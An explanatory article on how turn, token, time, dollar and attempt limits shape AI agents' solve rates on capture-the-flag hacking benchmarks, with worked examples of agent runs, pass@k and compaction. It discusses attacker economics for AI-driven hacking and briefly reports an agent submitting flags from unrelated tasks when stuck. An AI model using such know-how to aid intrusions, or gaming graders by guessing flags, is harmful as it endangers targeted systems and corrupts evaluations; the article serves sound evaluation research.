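# How turn, token, time and cost limits shape the scores of AI agents on capture-the-flag challenges

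## How an AI agent attempts a CTF challenge and what can stop it

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a computer-security puzzle. The puzzle's creator hides a short string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable file or system, and players solve the puzzle by finding the flag and submitting it. The puzzles come from competitions for human players and cover cryptography, websites, compiled programs and digital forensics. Researchers now use them to measure how well AI systems can hack, partly because they are easy to grade by checking whether the submitted string matches the flag. InterCode-CTF, one of the most popular collections, holds 100 tasks from picoCTF, a practice platform for high-school students. Cybench holds 40 harder challenges from four competitions. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, has its own private set.

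Such tests usually report a solve rate, the share of challenges (or of attempts) that end with the correct flag. Every test stops the AI system after a certain number of commands, amount of text or number of dollars, and a system that solves half the challenges under one limit may solve many more under a looser one. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a language model for security work, states that a Cybench score without a stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model". Missing budgets are common in other fields too. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 published sources on benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and found no token budget in 42 of them and no cap on turns in 57.

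### One puzzle, seven turns

The system under test is an agent, which is a language model in a loop. The model writes a command, a program around the model runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. That program, with its prompts, tools and memory rules, is the scaffold. Each pass through the loop is a turn, which some papers call a step, round or iteration.

*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of this loop from an InterCode-CTF forensics task. The agent made several tries with fls, a tool that lists the files in a copy of a disk, before it had the right entry. It then used icat to print the file, which contained the flag.

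Such a run might go as follows, with some details invented. The agent gets a task description and one starter file, a disk image. On turn 1 it lists the working folder and finds the image. On turn 2 it runs fls to list the files in the image, but gets an error because the image has several partitions and the command must specify where the right one starts. It reads the partition table on turn 3, lists the top folder of the main partition on turn 4, and opens a subfolder on turn 5, where it finds a file with a promising name and its index number. On turn 6 it uses icat with that number to print the file's contents, which include the flag. On turn 7 it submits the flag, the grader checks it against the correct one, and the run ends as solved.

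Many scaffolds follow a pattern called ReAct, short for reasoning and action, in which the model writes a short thought before each command. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* describes a version that repeats this loop until the model calls a submit tool. If the model stops issuing commands before then, it gets a message encouraging it to continue.

### The limits

UK AISI's *Setting Limits* is part of the manual for Inspect, the institute's evaluation software. It covers limits on clock time, working time, messages, turns, tokens and dollars, with a CTF test as the running example. A run that hits a limit is still scored, nearly always as "incorrect".

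A turn limit can stop an agent after it has found the flag but before it submits it. If the evaluator had stopped the disk-image run after six turns, the flag would have been on the agent's screen, but the run would have been recorded as a failure. Turtayev and colleagues began with InterCode-CTF's default of 10 turns, saw that agents "often found flags but couldn't submit them in time", and raised the limit to 12. The number of turns an agent gets also depends on what the evaluator counts. Inspect treats one call to the model as one turn, whereas its message limit covers every message in the conversation. A cap of 30 messages therefore leaves room for about 14 turns if the conversation opens with two messages and each command returns one output.

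A token budget limits the amount of text a model can process, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By default, Inspect counts input, output and the reasoning that some models produce before they answer. An evaluator can set it to count only output or to give input a lower weight. A budget of 500,000 tokens can therefore allow quite different amounts of work depending on the counting rule, because most of the tokens an agent uses in a long run are old text that the scaffold sends again.

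The context window is a separate limit, the most text that a model can take in at one call. When a long run fills it, the evaluator can end the attempt or, as UK AISI suggests, shorten or summarise the old messages so that the run can continue. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a CTF test in which a run stopped at the correct flag, a full context window or 2.5 million tokens, whichever came first.

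Shortening can still ruin a run. Turtayev and colleagues gave their baseline agent only its last five commands and outputs, and the scaffold cut each output to 500 characters. A file listing can easily be longer than that, and if the name of the right file comes at character 900, the agent never sees it. By turn 8 the error message from turn 2 is gone too, so the agent may run the same bad command again. Their later agents saw the whole history, with up to 3,500 characters per output. Some shortening was necessary because about a tenth of the outputs would have overflowed the context window.

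A timeout on single commands is milder because the agent can carry on afterward. In the main experiments of McFadyen and colleagues, the scaffold killed any command that ran past 180 seconds and returned an error. Some challenges require slow commands, such as a password search, and an agent that cannot finish one has to find another approach. When Turtayev and colleagues cut their timeout from five minutes to ten seconds, the number of solved tasks fell from 81 to 78 out of 85, a drop that could be due to chance.

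A clock-time limit counts delays that the agent didn't cause. For example, time the scaffold spends waiting for an overloaded model provider counts toward a 15-minute limit. Inspect therefore offers a limit on working time, which excludes such waits. Working time can be undercounted, so UK AISI advises evaluators to set a clock limit as well.

Under a dollar cap, the software multiplies the tokens used so far by the provider's prices and stops the run when the total exceeds the cap. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran their agents this way in *Beyond Success Rate* and scored every run that exceeded the cap as a failure. The agents had no information about their dollar or token budgets, so they could not speed up as they approached the limit. If the provider cuts its prices, the same model can use more tokens under the same cap.

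The evaluator also decides how many attempts the agent gets, where an attempt is one complete run from a fresh start. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, describe the procedure as two nested loops. The inner loop runs for up to N turns within an attempt, and the outer loop runs for up to k attempts, with the agent's memory wiped before each. Repeated attempts require a target that can be reset, such as a copy of a file. A live login page that locks the account after several wrong passwords can't be reset, so k is 1.

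The evaluator may limit how many flags the agent can submit in an attempt. UK AISI allows one by default, so an agent that finds the flag but leaves off the "picoCTF{ }" wrapper fails if the grader requires the full string. Kassianik and colleagues allowed three submissions, and the test in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* had no limit.

Evaluators usually set several limits at once, and a run stops when it reaches any one of them. Suppose the caps are 30 turns, 500,000 tokens and 15 minutes. An agent that relies on slow password searches might run out of time at turn 9, while one that prints whole log files might run out of tokens at turn 15. Raising the turn cap to 100 would help neither agent. An evaluator who varied only that cap would report that extra turns don't help, even though the other caps had stopped the runs. McFadyen and colleagues similarly warn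 that when success rates level off as token budgets grow, a turn cap or timeout may be the cause.

The score also doesn't separate these runs from hopeless ones. Wei and colleagues note that some agents get stuck in one direction and issue the same command over and over, and more turns would do little to help them. Such an agent gets zero at turn 6, and so does the disk-image agent with the flag already on its screen. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, a model that refused the task also got zero, as did one whose provider's connection failed. The solve rate counts all of these as failures, so a reader would need the transcripts to tell them apart.

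### Why thirty turns cost more than eight times as much as ten

A turn cap and a token cap are different limits because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Microsoft's *Compaction*, a guide for agent developers, explains that every call includes the full conversation history. The scaffold therefore resends the task description and the first output on every turn from turn 2 to the end.

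Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the history. The model reads 1,000 tokens on turn 1, 2,000 on turn 2 and n thousand on turn n. The total input after n turns is

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2.

That comes to 55,000 tokens after 10 turns, 465,000 after 30 and about 5 million after 100, so a run of 100 turns uses about 92 times as many tokens as a run of 10.

By the same arithmetic, the number of turns grows more slowly than the token budget. Counting input alone, a budget of 500,000 tokens allows 31 such turns, and doubling it allows only 13 more. An agent whose turns each add 4,000 tokens gets 15 turns from the same 500,000. Switching from a turn cap to a token cap therefore favours terse agents over those that pack a lot into each turn, and can change their ranking.

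Real runs show the same steep growth. Evaluators of SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark, had used caps of 50 to 250 turns. McFadyen and colleagues found that their own runs had used 473,000 tokens by turn 50 and 16 million by turn 250. That is about 34 times the tokens for five times the turns, while the formula predicts about 25 times. Two measurements are too few to test the formula, and real turns vary in length, but the figures show that turn counts and token counts are not interchangeable.

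Prompt caching lowers the cost of a run but not the number of tokens it uses. The provider stores text it has already processed and charges less to read it again. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and, on most models, a tenth of the normal price to read it back. In the 100-turn example, 100,000 input tokens are new and the other 4.95 million are repeats. At an assumed $2 per million input tokens, the input costs $10.10 without caching and about $1.24 with it. For the 10-turn run, caching cuts the input cost from 11 cents to about 3, a proportionally smaller saving because a smaller share of the input is repeated.

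Inspect's default token count includes cached text in full, so caching lets an agent run longer under a dollar cap but not under a token cap. If a slow command delays the next call by more than five minutes, the cached text can expire and that call loses the discount.

### Compaction

Cached tokens still take up space in the context window. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, a 200,000-token window is full after 200 turns. The scaffold can keep the run going by compaction, which means replacing the earlier part of the history with shorter text.

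UK AISI's *Compaction* describes several ways to shorten the text that the model reads. A model can write a summary, the scaffold can delete old command outputs or drop the oldest messages, or the provider can compress the conversation with its own method. By default, Inspect shortens the text when the input reaches 90% of the context window, the threshold that Kassianik and colleagues used. McFadyen and colleagues set theirs at 130,000 tokens. The standard summary prompt calls for the task, the current state, important discoveries, next steps and any context worth preserving. The scaffold keeps the full history on file.

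Compaction also slows the growth in token use. Suppose it starts when the history reaches 130,000 tokens and leaves a summary of 5,000. No call then has much more than 130,000 input tokens, and a 500-turn run uses about 34 million in total, compared with the 125 million that the formula gives for a full history. But compaction loses detail, and if the summary of the disk-image run omits where the main partition starts, the agent has to work it out again. UK AISI does not count compaction calls as turns, so they do not use up a turn cap.

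### Repeated attempts and pass@k

Agents are erratic. Turtayev and colleagues watched agents solve a task on one attempt and fail it on another with identical settings. Evaluators therefore often make several attempts and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a challenge succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

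An agent that solves a challenge in one attempt out of five (p = 0.2) has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (k = 10), since 1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89.

In practice nobody knows p. Wei and colleagues use an estimate that they take from earlier work by Chen and colleagues. The evaluator makes n attempts, counts the c successes, and works out what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains at least one success:

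pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. With 12 attempts, 3 successes and k = 5, the estimate is 1 − 126/792, or 84%. The evaluator does this for each challenge and then averages.

Pass@10 has to be calculated for each challenge before averaging. Treating a benchmark-wide solve rate of 20% as the chance of solving every challenge gives a pass@10 of 89%. But if the agent always solves a fifth of the challenges and never solves the rest, its score stays at 20% however many attempts it makes. Repeated attempts help only on challenges that the agent sometimes solves, and the average solve rate doesn't show how many of those there are. Ten attempts of up to 30 turns each also raise the budget to as many as 300 turns per challenge.

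### Success curves and replayed caps

A solve rate under one cap is a single number, but the runs behind it contain more, because each successful run succeeded at a particular moment. A success curve makes use of this by plotting the solve rate against the budget consumed. McFadyen and colleagues define it in tokens. For run i of a pass-or-fail task, let s_i be 1 if any submission was correct and 0 otherwise, and let κ_i be the number of tokens consumed when the first correct submission came in. At budget t,

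S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The curve is the average of S_i(t) over all the runs. So a run counts as solved at budget t only if it had succeeded by t. Here are five invented runs, all made under a cap of 2 million tokens:

| Run | Tokens at first correct flag | Solved at 500,000? | Solved at 2,000,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | yes | yes |
| B | 300,000 | yes | yes |
| C | 900,000 | no | yes |
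| D | 1,800,000 | no | yes |
| E | none | no | no |
| Solve rate | | 40% | 80% |

The curve starts at zero and rises by 20 percentage points at each success, the last at 1.8 million tokens. Because it was still rising so close to the cap, 80% may not be the agent's ceiling. Run E might have succeeded with another 100,000 tokens, or it might have had no chance from the start. The curve can flatten but never fall, because a run solved at one budget also counts as solved at every larger budget.

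The column for 500,000 tokens is an example of a replayed cap, meaning that the limit was applied after the runs had finished. A run counts as failed if it had not succeeded within the limit. Kassianik and colleagues do the same in dollars. They add up the spending in each finished Cybench run, call by call, and mark the run as failed once the total crosses $0.80. This method requires no new runs, and because it compares budgets on the same runs, luck cannot favour one budget over the other.

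However, a replay can only show the effect of a cap lower than the one in the original run. One model in that study, DeepSeek v4 Pro, had run on Cybench under a real cap of $0.75, so a replay at $0.80 changed nothing. Kassianik and colleagues warn against concluding from this that a larger budget would not help the model.

A replay also assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under the lower cap. This assumption is reasonably safe for agents that do not know their budget. But an agent that knows it has only four turns might skip the partition table and search the raw disk image for "picoCTF". It might well find the flag that way, yet a replay of its seven-turn run, cut off at four turns, would count as a failure.

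## The limits that published CTF evaluations have used

Published CTF tests have used limits that differ by more than a factor of a thousand. At the low end, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten turns per task in *Language Agents as Hackers*, which introduced InterCode-CTF in 2023, and mentioned no other limit. Turtayev and colleagues built their baseline on InterCode's agent, with a memory of five past turns and outputs cut to 500 characters. Under those settings, the remembered outputs come to roughly 600 tokens. If the prompt and the agent's own commands bring each call to 2,000 tokens, ten turns use only about 20,000.

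*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) allowed 15 turns on challenges that had taken the fastest human teams from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. The model could read 6,000 tokens and write 2,000, and it saw only the opening prompt and the last three turns. If those token limits apply to each call, which seems the natural reading, a full run uses at most 15 × 8,000 = 120,000 tokens. Of the eight models tested, OpenAI's o1-preview often returned an empty response at 2,000 output tokens, presumably because its hidden reasoning had used them up, so Zhang and colleagues raised the output limit to 32,768 only for o1-preview. Its maximum for a full run is therefore about 580,000 tokens, nearly five times that of the other models.

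Cybench also has a guided mode, in which the agent answers a series of questions that lead toward the flag and gets 5 turns for each. The MOTP challenge has five questions, so an agent can take up to 25 turns on it. A higher guided score on such a challenge could come from the extra turns as well as the hints.

In *NYU CTF Bench* (2024), a test of 200 challenges from New York University's annual competition, each model had 48 hours and five attempts. A run also failed if it filled the model's context window or exceeded a maximum number of rounds, which the description of the experiments doesn't specify.

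Later evaluations moved to dollar and token limits. *D-CIPHER* (2025) presents a team of three kinds of agent that share a budget of $3 per challenge. An auto-prompter explores the challenge and writes the opening prompt, a planner divides the work into tasks, and an executor carries out each task and reports back. The auto-prompter gets 5 turns, the planner 30 and each executor 100. Each task goes to a new executor, so a planner that delegated on every turn could trigger 3,000 executor turns. An expensive model would use up the $3 long before that, so the turn caps would hardly matter. Kassianik and colleagues set no overall turn cap and gave most of their models $2.10 per Cybench run.

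The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports results at 2.5 million tokens per task on a private set of self-contained hacking tasks. McFadyen and colleagues draw on the institute's runs on 71 CTF tasks at 50 million tokens. The institute uses up to 100 million tokens for its cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks rather than single puzzles.

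In the table, "not stated" means that the description of the experiments gives no figure.

| Evaluation | Turns per attempt | Tokens or dollars per attempt | What the agent sees of its past | Time limit | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, InterCode-CTF, 2023 | 10 | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| *NYU CTF Bench*, 2024 | capped, number not stated | the model's context window | not stated | 48 hours | 5 |
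| Zhang and colleagues, Cybench, 2024 | 15, or 5 per guiding question | 6,000 tokens in, 2,000 out | last 3 turns | not stated | 1, or 3 in tests of scaffolds |
| Turtayev and colleagues, InterCode-CTF, 2024 | 10, 12 or 30 | not stated | baseline: last 5 turns, 500 characters per output; later agents: all turns, 3,500 characters | 5 minutes per command for the best agent | 1, 5 or 10 |
| *D-CIPHER*, three benchmarks, 2025 | 5, 30 and 100, by type of agent | $3 | executors: last 5 commands and outputs; 25,000 characters per output | not stated | not stated |
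| Kassianik and colleagues, Cybench, 2026 | not stated | $2.10, or $0.75 for one model | compaction at 90% of the context window | not stated | 3 |
| AISI, private tasks, 2026 | not stated | 2.5 million tokens | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| McFadyen and colleagues, 71 private CTF tasks, 2026 | not stated | 50 million tokens | compaction | not stated | 5 |

Four of the eight rows give a numeric turn limit, two give a total token budget, two give a dollar cap, and no row is complete. Reporting is still better than in the other fields that McFadyen and colleagues surveyed, where hardly any source gave a turn cap. But this comparison overstates how well CTF research reports limits, because several of these papers are about agent design or budgets, and the researchers had more reason than most to report their settings.

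Authors also tend to leave out the limits when they quote one another's scores. Turtayev and colleagues compare their result with those of Google DeepMind's 2024 evaluation of dangerous capabilities and of EnIGMA, an agent with interactive debugging tools, but their table lists only tasks solved, not turns or attempts. The results table in *D-CIPHER* does give a cost for EnIGMA, but it is the average cost of a solved challenge, between $0.35 and $1.71 depending on the model and benchmark. A reader can't work out the cap from that average because it excludes failed runs, which are the most likely to have hit the cap. For example, *D-CIPHER*'s own agents, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, spent an average of $0.30 on each Cybench challenge they solved, a tenth of their cap.

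### How many attempts, and what counts as a success

The largest attempt counts come from system cards, the reports that AI companies publish alongside new models. Wei and colleagues list 30 attempts for Anthropic's 2025 card on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and pass@12 for OpenAI's 2025 card on o3 and o4-mini. They also list 10 attempts of up to 100 turns each, or up to 1,000 turns per challenge, for the 2024 joint test of OpenAI's o1 by the UK and US AI safety institutes.

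Their list has a cross in the turn column for both system cards, but the companies may still have capped their agents' turns. Cybench has a cross in the same column despite its 15-turn limit, so the cross seems to mark a limit that a study did not vary.

These counts matter most for challenges that an agent rarely solves. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the pass@k formula gives the following chances of at least one success:

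| Attempts | Evaluation with that number | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cybench, main results | 5% |
| 3 | Cybench, tests of scaffolds | 14% |
| 5 | *NYU CTF Bench* | 23% |
| 10 | UK and US test of o1 | 40% |
| 12 | o3 and o4-mini system card | 46% |
| 30 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card | 79% |

According to Wei and colleagues, OpenAI computed its pass@12 from 16 runs. With those numbers, the standard estimate gives a pass@12 of 75% to a challenge solved in only one run, and 95% to a challenge solved in two. The same agent on the same challenge could therefore look nearly hopeless by its single-run success rate and fairly reliable by its pass@12.

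The effect of multiple attempts on a score depends on how the evaluator combines them. Zhang and colleagues took the best of three attempts in their tests of scaffolds, and *NYU CTF Bench* counted a challenge as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Kassianik and colleagues averaged three runs per challenge, and McFadyen and colleagues averaged five. Averaging makes a score steadier without raising it, while taking the best result raises the score when an agent's results vary between attempts. In Zhang and colleagues' results, GPT-4o went from 12.5% with one attempt to 17.5% with the best of three, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 17.5%.

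Evaluations also differ on whether the agent has to submit the flag. InterCode-CTF requires it. Cybench gives credit as soon as the flag appears in a command's output, and *D-CIPHER* counts a flag that appears anywhere in the agents' conversation. Under either of these looser rules, an agent that prints the flag succeeds even if the evaluator stops it before it can submit. A 15-turn cap is therefore slightly looser on Cybench than on InterCode-CTF.

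Some agents quit before they reach a cap. The agents in *NYU CTF Bench* had a tool for giving up, and 53% of Claude 3's failures ended with the model giving up or returning no answer. A higher turn cap may not help much when a model gives up early. Wei and colleagues started from the same scaffold but removed the tool so that the agent would keep trying.

### Why evaluators chose these limits

AISI gives the fullest explanation for its limit. It uses its results at 2.5 million tokens to estimate time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that it completes at a chosen success rate, here 80%. A fixed budget lets AISI compare models tested at different dates. The cap is also needed because AISI can't estimate where a model starts to fail without seeing some failures, and the newest models hardly fail without a cap.

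The institute acknowledges that its cap of 2.5 million tokens understates what the models can do. Six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under the cap. It solved the sixth on every attempt once the institute removed the cap, so the token budget had limited its score on that task. The cap is defensible for tracking a trend, but scores under it don't show what a well-funded attacker could do with GPT-5.5.

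*NYU CTF Bench* took its 48-hour limit from the human competitions that supplied the challenges, but the same limit is much looser for an agent. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4 took ten turns in under 30 seconds, a pace that would allow more than 50,000 turns in 48 hours. The list of failure types in *NYU CTF Bench* does not include running out of time. The limits that stopped agents were the number of rounds and the context window, neither of which has a counterpart in a human competition.

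Evaluations also often set limits to save money or compute. Kassianik and colleagues capped spending to manage the total cost. Turtayev and colleagues gave o1-preview only one attempt per task because of the compute it required, but also tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o with ten attempts. Their baseline results therefore have no ten-attempt score for o1-preview, which did best with one attempt.

In one experiment, Wei and colleagues deliberately gave a hypothetical attacker only eight hours on a single H100, a processor common in AI data centres, to improve an agent. Some proposed laws, such as California's vetoed SB-1047, cover modified versions of a model up to a threshold of computing power. They wanted to find out how much an attacker could gain with very little computing power. A low cap suits that purpose because an attacker with more could achieve at least the same improvement.

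The remaining choices have little or no explanation. Yang and colleagues don't say why they chose a limit of ten turns, and Zhang and colleagues justify only the exception for o1-preview. *D-CIPHER* explains that it cuts history and output to keep the context window from filling up, but gives no reason for its $3 limit.

### Whether agents know the limit, and how many runs reach it

Most of these agents seem not to have been told their limits. Yang and colleagues' prompt, which they print in full, instructs the agent to use multiple turns and explore the file system but does not mention the ten-turn limit. The default prompt in *NYU CTF Bench* does not mention a limit either, and Kassianik and colleagues' agents were not told their budget. *D-CIPHER* is a partial exception. When an executor runs out of turns, the software prompts it one last time for a summary of its work, so the planner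 can still use what the executor found.

Few evaluators report how many runs ended at the cap, and a high number doesn't necessarily mean the cap was too low. Yang and colleagues report that all 60 of GPT-4's failures used the full ten turns, but all 40 successes came within the first four. In the later turns, GPT-4 mostly repeated earlier commands with small changes, so more turns would probably have done little for that agent. Turtayev and colleagues used the same limit with different models and a reworked agent, and found that some agents reached flags too late to submit them. The cap may have kept those agents from solving several tasks.

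*NYU CTF Bench* breaks down each model's failures by cause. Mixtral and LLaMA solved no challenges, and all their failures came from wrong answers. The other three models often failed because they reached a limit.

| Model | Failures from too many rounds | Failures from a full context window | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 17.6% | 24.6% | 42.2% |
| GPT-4 | 24.9% | 4.6% | 29.5% |
| Claude 3 | 42.7% | 0% | 42.7% |

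GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 hit a limit about equally often, but GPT-3.5, which had the smaller context window, mostly ran out of context, while Claude 3 ran out of rounds. Raising the round cap would have helped Claude 3 more, if it helped either model. A breakdown like this lets readers put an upper bound on the share of failures that a higher cap might have turned into successes. Kassianik and colleagues say only that most successful models finished well below the cap.

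### Scores that cannot be compared

The InterCode baseline allowed about 20,000 tokens per attempt, by the rough estimate above. Most models on Cybench had at most 120,000, and the UK institute set limits of 2.5 million and 50 million. The largest limit is about 2,500 times the smallest. Turn limits vary less, from 10 to 100 per attempt, although the o1 test allowed ten attempts, for a total of 1,000 turns. Dollar caps cannot be converted to tokens or turns without further information. Under the same $2.10 cap, GPT-5.5 averaged 21 tool calls per Cybench run and DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged 145.

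Some of this spread is reasonable, because harder tasks need higher limits. InterCode-CTF tasks took Yang and colleagues an average of 3.5 minutes each, while the longest task in the UK institute's set would take an expert 12 hours. But comparisons of scores on the same benchmark, or on similar ones, are misleading when they ignore differences in the limits.

The original InterCode-CTF evaluation reported 40 out of 100 tasks solved, and Turtayev and colleagues later reported 81 out of 85. The two evaluations differed in the model, turn cap, number of attempts and memory, and the later team dropped 15 tasks that it considered unsolvable. Google DeepMind's evaluation used 81 tasks. Because of these differences, the gaps between the three evaluations' scores don't measure how much the models improved.

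For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Cybench, Zhang and colleagues report 17.5% and *D-CIPHER* reports 22.5%, a gap of two challenges out of 40. Dividing the work between several agents might explain the gap, but the *D-CIPHER* agents also had more turns and could read much longer outputs. Kassianik and colleagues' Cybench scores aren't comparable with either result, because their agents had a dollar cap, three chances to submit and compaction.

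Comparing scores across system cards is also unreliable. A pass@12 from OpenAI and a result from 30 attempts at Anthropic would differ even if the two models were equally good and the challenges identical. Similarly, the UK institute's time horizon measured at 2.5 million tokens does not directly indicate the solve rate at 50 million, where all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap.

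Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, but they also need checking. Zhang and colleagues ran seven of their eight models under identical limits and gave the eighth, o1-preview, a larger token allowance. o1-preview solved 10% of the challenges, compared with 17.5% for the best model. It had more tokens to work with, so the budget is unlikely to explain its lower score. If it had scored highest, it would have been unclear whether the model or the extra tokens were responsible.

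## Three readings of a score obtained under a limit

Researchers can agree on a score and still disagree about what it means. Suppose two agents attempt the same set of challenges, with these invented results:

| | Solved at 500,000 tokens | Solved at 2 million | Solved at 10 million | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40% | 43% | 45% | $2.00 |
| Agent B | 30% | 50% | 70% | $0.50 |

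An evaluator who caps runs at 500,000 tokens would rank A first. A company with $1 to spend per challenge could buy 500,000 tokens from A or 2 million from B, and would solve more challenges with B. An official who worries about well-funded criminals would look at the results at 10 million tokens, where B is far ahead and may still be improving. Each approach has defenders among the people who run or study CTF tests.

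### The score as a lower bound

A success shows that an agent can solve a challenge, but an agent that fails at the cap might have succeeded with a higher one. Statisticians call such data censored. When a medical study ends while some patients are still alive, for example, the researchers know only a minimum survival time for those patients. Apart from luck, an agent that doesn't know its budget should solve at least as many challenges at any larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues liken testing an agent with a modest token budget and a single submission to testing a human expert under severe time pressure.

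Even with their own generous budgets, the scores are only a lower bound on what the models can do. They deliberately used simple methods that work on any benchmark, and a scaffold built for hacking might get more out of the same models.

Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, cite past underestimates to argue that the hacking abilities of language models are "underelicited", meaning that evaluators have not done enough to bring them out. One of their examples is Project Naptime, in which Google's Project Zero security team redesigned the agent used on a Meta benchmark. The score rose from 5% to 100% on one type of memory bug and from 24% to 76% on another. Naptime supports the view that a low score can be the evaluator's fault. But since Turtayev and colleagues credit the agent's design, it doesn't show how much a larger budget alone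 would add.

The argument is most pressing when the concern is crime, because an attacker doesn't have to accept the evaluator's cap. Wei and colleagues, a group led from Princeton University, explain why attackers might spend far more. One reason is that a successful hack is easy to recognize. A decrypted message is readable, and a working break-in gives the attacker access they didn't have before. An attacker can therefore run an agent a thousand times and keep the one success without checking the failures by hand, whereas someone who generated a thousand legal opinions would have to read them all to find the good one.

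An attacker's potential profits can also justify a large budget. Wei and colleagues cite an estimate that ransomware alone moves more than a billion dollars a year from victims to attackers. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, joint work with the security company Irregular, puts the average cost of a run with a 50-million-token limit at about $10. Suppose an agent breaks into a type of system in 1% of such runs. An evaluator who made one attempt would almost certainly record a failure, but an attacker who kept trying would need 100 runs on average, costing $1,000, and would make a large profit if the break-in were worth $50,000.

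Wei and colleagues point out that attackers can often make their own copy of a target by studying it from outside and imitating its behaviour. They can then practise on the copy, train the model on its own successful runs or redesign the scaffold before they attack the real target. The group therefore recommends that evaluators raise the number of attempts and turns until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped.

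AISI and Irregular are concerned with the decisions that governments and companies base on these scores. In their hypothetical example, a model that solves 5% of tasks at 2 million tokens might solve 30% at 50 million. If a safety rule applied to models that score above 20%, the token cap would determine whether it covered this model. They conclude that policymakers need estimates of a model's maximum performance, and that evaluators should disclose their limits so that readers can tell whether a low score is due to a weak model or a tight limit.

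However, a lower bound doesn't show how much higher the score would be without the limit. An agent that scores 17.5% under a cap might score 18% without it, or 100%. Anyone can blame a low score on the cap, even though some agents would fail at any budget. Only a test with a larger budget can show whether the cap was responsible. Because that test is also capped, its score is a lower bound too.

The attacker's advantages also shrink against live systems that can't be reset, where a large compute budget doesn't allow more attempts. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend separate risk assessments for targets that can be reset and targets that can't. Most CTF challenges can be reset, so a score from many attempts is better evidence about attacks on copied files and programs than about attacks on live networks.

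### A fixed and modest cap

The case for a fixed cap is that if two models had different budgets, either the model or the budget could explain the difference in their scores. *CT0*, by Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of the security company Alias Robotics, applies this reasoning strictly. It splits Cybench's 40 challenges into 171 subtasks with known answers and gives every model one attempt at each subtask, with at most five turns. The token limits are 200,000 for input and 32,000 for output, and extended reasoning is off.

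Mayoral-Vilches accepts that scores from many attempts, such as OpenAI's pass@12, are "legitimate upper bounds for risk governance". He objects to putting them on the same chart as single-attempt scores, because the gap between the two for the same model comes only from the extra budget. He describes his own scores as a floor that others can reproduce. He therefore agrees with those who read capped scores as lower bounds when the cap is low, but not when it is high. By their argument, pass@12 is also a lower bound, since an attacker could make a thousand attempts.

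Comparisons over time need a fixed cap even more than comparisons between current models do, which is why AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens. The limit makes scores understate what models can do, but it need not distort the trend. If the cap halves every model's time horizon, the horizon still doubles at the same rate as without the cap.

That defence depends on the cap affecting all models equally, but AISI reports that newer models benefit more from higher limits, so a fixed cap can make progress look slower than it is. Suppose the cap reduces one model's measured horizon to half its true length, and that of a model released a year later to a quarter. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the measured horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months, or about 2.6 times a year. The true horizon would then have doubled about 3.6 times in that year, or once every 3.4 months.

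A low cap also keeps a benchmark useful for longer, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. The strongest models solved more than 80% of 33 Cybench challenges under an earlier protocol at Alias Robotics, which allowed three attempts with hundreds of interactions in each. Mayoral-Vilches found that the test no longer separated those models. The best model solves 56.1% of the subtasks under the five-turn limit.

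Long runs also leave evaluators less money for repeated runs, which they need to tell a real difference from luck. When Zhang and colleagues gave two models on Cybench their full history instead of the last three turns, the runs used so many tokens that the team made only one attempt per challenge. They caution that this makes strong claims difficult. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) tested ten models on ten challenges, with only three runs per model on each challenge because of cost.

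Some evaluators also worry that long runs reward guessing. Blind guessing is unlikely to succeed when a flag is long and random, since ten random hexadecimal digits allow about a trillion combinations. The risk is greater when the answer is short, such as a file name, or when the model has seen the flag in its training data. Turtayev and colleagues noticed that an agent running on GPT-3.5 sometimes submitted flags from unrelated tasks when it was stuck. To check, they asked an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks and allowed it 12 turns. It got nine right, seven of them in only one or two turns. The team took this speed as a sign that the tasks were easy, but the experiment did not settle whether the models had memorised flags.

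A turn cap limits guessing, but it also cuts off legitimate work. A cap on submissions, such as the limit of three that Kassianik and colleagues set, targets guessing more precisely. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions in their main experiments, which covered fields other than hacking. When they counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most of those benchmarks. An attacker who tries 999 passwords needs only one to work, so counting any correct submission as a solve suits a risk assessment better than a comparison of skill.

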